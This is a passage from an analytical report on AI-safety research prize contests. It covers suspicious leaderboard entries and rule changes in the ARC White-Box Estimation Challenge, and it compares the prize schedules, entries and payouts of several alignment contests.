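The leaderboard also attracted suspicious entries. The two best scores in Phase 1 were far lower than any published method could explain, one of them nearly a thousand times lower than Team Puffi's. Both had disappeared from the leaderboard by the time of jamesrahenry's August update, without a public explanation. *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner, 2026) pointed to another submission that did varying amounts of computation on the 50 public test networks but exactly the same amount on the 50 private ones. Its author might have tuned it to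 the public networks. Such tuning would not help in a final ranking on new networks, but while the entry stays on the leaderboard, it can discourage honest competitors by making them think they are much further behind than they are.

### How the contest changed between phases

The best methods in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge tended to be variations of sampling, which was not what ARC had hoped for. ARC responded by changing the task rather than moving money from the score prizes to the contribution prize. It made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that other approaches would be more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

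The organizers also closed some loopholes. In Phase 1, a program could do calculations outside the software that counts its operations, and AIcrowd penalized the time this took. Several entrants studied the penalties and found ways to do the same calculations with a smaller penalty. One improved a score by 7.5% this way without making the predictions more accurate. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all outside calculation and cut the number of submissions allowed from 50 a day to 10.

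These changes probably brought the score closer to what ARC wanted to measure. They also required entrants to adapt their programs to a new network and new rules, which is easier for a full-time team than for someone working in the evenings. ARC had told entrants from the start to expect changes, and the early rounds let it find problems before most of the money was at stake, which a funder running a single contest with fixed rules cannot do.

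AIcrowd opened Phase 2 while it was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries, so entrants had to decide whether to continue without knowing if they had won any of the $50,000 for Phase 1. The winners also could not yet live on the money during the second half of the contest, which is how the progress prizes described earlier supported people. Publishing the methods was more useful at this point than the prizes, since everyone could read the write-ups before starting Phase 2.

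The original timetable set 1 October for results, but AIcrowd moved the submission deadline to 17 October. One entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The Phase 1 score, contribution and community prizes were all still undecided when Phase 2 opened, so the public leaderboard is only a rough guide to who earned what.

The same entrant, who lives in Ukraine, was worried about the paperwork because winners have 14 days to return their documents, and some take longer than that to obtain in Ukraine. AIcrowd replied that it pays by international bank transfer and that the tax forms depend on where the winner lives. It added that people in places under comprehensive sanctions can compete and keep their rank but cannot receive a prize. No prize schedule, whether single, tiered or flat, can therefore give them a cash incentive.

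ARC's recent research experience raises the question of how much longer contests like this will pay for human work. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that ARC spent about a person-year on a mathematical conjecture before an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. They call this a strategic mistake because they could have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

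The conjecture was separate from the contest, but a contest with a precise score has the same weakness, and its score prizes may mainly pay for computing power. ARC says it is running the contest partly to test how far AI can get, but it is less sure that it can learn general lessons from programs written mostly by AI. The contribution prize, which pays for those lessons, is only a fifth of the main prize money.

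### Why the contests cannot settle the choice of schedule

The table compares the four contests with the fullest records.

| Contest | How the organisers divided the money | Entries | Prizes | Money | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Several judged prizes in each of four rounds | 99 | 17 paid | $60,000 paid | $606 |
| ELK, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 for meeting a standard, and $1,000 mentions | 197 | 56 paid | $274,000 paid | $1,391 |
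| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000, with standards | Over 80 | 11 paid | $55,000 paid of $250,000 | Under $690 |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | Three score prizes and one contribution prize in each phase, plus community prizes | At least 1,405 graded submissions in Phase 1 | Eight main prizes offered | $150,000 offered | Not comparable |

ELK drew about twice as many entries as all four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize combined and paid more than twice as much per entry. We can't attribute the difference to threshold prizes, because ELK also had far more money, a single well-explained problem and organisers who answered questions, and it took place when more people were working on alignment. Any of these could have attracted more entrants.

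Entries are hard to compare across contests. An essay for the AI Alignment Prize might have taken months of thought, while a White-Box submission could be a program with one number changed. The White-Box contest had by far the most submissions, but this may be because it was the easiest to enter repeatedly, not the most popular.

The White-Box contest came closest to running the same contest twice, but it doubled every main prize in Phase 2, which kept the proportions the same. Comparing the two phases therefore cannot show whether entrants would have preferred a larger first prize or a larger third one. The AI Alignment Prize varied the number of winners from two to six, but its judges chose the number after seeing the entries, so some rounds may have had more winners only because their entries were stronger.

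The prizes also lack a common measure of what funders got for their money. The White-Box scores measure error on random networks, the Inverse Scaling organisers judged the importance of test cases, and ARC paid for ELK proposals partly to teach people. A prize can do badly on one measure and well on another. Apart from a few comments, like the one from the reader who had a job and couldn't spare a month, nobody recorded who read the rules and decided not to enter.
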